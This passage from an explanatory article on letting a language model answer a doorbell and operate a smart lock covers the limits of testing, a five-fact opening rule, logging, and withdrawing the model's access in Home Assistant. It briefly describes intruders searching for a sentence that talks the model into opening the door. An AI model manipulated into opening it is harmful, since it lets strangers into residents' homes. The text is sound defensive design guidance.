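A computer could send the model 30,000 transcripts in a day or so, but they wouldn't substitute for 30,000 different real visits. Replaying 300 recordings 100 times each tests how consistently the model handles those 300 visits, but gives little evidence of how it would handle the next visitor. If a program invented 30,000 different visitors, the results would apply only to invented visitors. The count also has to start over whenever the model is updated. If the provider updates it twice a year, about 900 real visits take place between updates. Even if the model made no errors in those visits, that would show only that its error rate is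 probably below about 1 in 300.

The rule of three also works only if future visitors resemble the ones in the test. An intruder looks for a sentence that will open the door, and once he has found one, his chance of getting in may be close to 100%, however small the average rate is. A household therefore can't show by testing that a model is safe to control its door. A manufacturer could run far more tests, but would still face the same problem with intruders.

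### A rule that someone can check completely

The redesign's rule for opening the door depends on only five facts, each of which is either true or false:

$$\text{open} = (C \land S \land U) \lor (R \land F).$$

The door should open if either the code matches one on the lock ($C$), the time is within the booked slot ($S$), and nobody has used the code before ($U$), or a resident has approved with the PIN ($R$) and the request hasn't expired ($F$). These five facts give $2^5 = 32$ combinations, of which 11 should open the door and 21 should leave it locked. The rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, so each combination needs only one trial, and an owner could try all 32 in an afternoon.

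The owner doesn't have to test what visitors might say, because a visitor's words aren't among the five facts. Those words are a language model's main input, and even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ possible ten-word answers, too many to test.

Checking the rule doesn't prove that the equipment follows it. For example, the lock has no access to the agenda and relies on the hub to remove an unused code at four o'clock. If the hub crashes at three, the code will still open the door at five, when the rule requires it to stay locked. The owner can find this fault by unplugging the hub during a booked visit and trying the code afterwards. A lock that enforces the code's expiry time itself avoids the fault. Tests can't rule out every hardware fault, but they can cover the cases the rule was written for.

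### What to log

If the door opens when it shouldn't, the owner needs to find out which part was responsible. For every visit, the log should contain:

- the time, the picture, the recording and the transcript;
- the model's name and version, and the version of its instructions;
- each tool call, with its arguments and result;
- the rule's decision and the facts behind it;
- who approved the request, and when;
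- the command sent to the lock, and the position the lock reported afterwards.

With both the recording and the transcript, the owner can tell a misheard word from a bad decision. The last item matters because the command records only the hub's instruction. Refusals and unanswered requests belong in the log too, since nobody can calculate an error rate from the openings alone.

Home Assistant now provides some of this. Since version 2026.4, its Assist window has had a "Show details" section that lists the model's tool calls with their arguments and results, though Frenck notes that it appears only in the desktop web interface. Automations also have traces, which show what each step did. Both help find a fault on the same day, but an owner who wants to investigate last month's visit needs a separate file, kept where neither the model nor the doorbell can change it.

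The log should not contain door codes. Matter locks help because they never return a stored PIN, according to Home Assistant's *Set a Matter lock credential*. The message to the guest still contains the PIN, though, and the automation's trace may too. The system should automatically delete pictures and recordings after a few weeks, since they also show when the residents come and go.

### Withdrawing access

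Any adult in the house should be able to cut the model off without help from the person who installed it. The quickest way is to unplug the doorbell, which requires only a labelled plug indoors and leaves the keypad, the inside handle and the metal key working.

After that, the owner can withdraw the doorbell's permissions one by one. The original doorbell is fragile because transcription and decisions share an OpenAI account, but this also means that cancelling one key stops both. The owner should also cancel the doorbell's login to the hub and its Telegram token. In Home Assistant, the Expose tab under "Voice assistants" lists what Assist can control. The whole list is worth reading because a lock may be on it by default.

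Automations the model wrote are easy to overlook. They keep running on the hub after the model is removed, so the owner has to find and delete them separately.

Guests' codes need the same attention. Home Assistant's *Get lock users* describes how to list everyone with access to a Matter lock. Deleting a cleaner's PIN may not keep her out. Home Assistant's *Clear lock credential* warns that the user and any other credentials stay on the lock, so her radio tag would still open the door. Removing her as a user avoids this, but the command in Home Assistant's *Clear lock user* identifies the person to remove by number, and 65534 removes everybody. A model with access to this command could cancel the whole family's codes with one wrong number, so the command belongs on the list of things the model can't reach.
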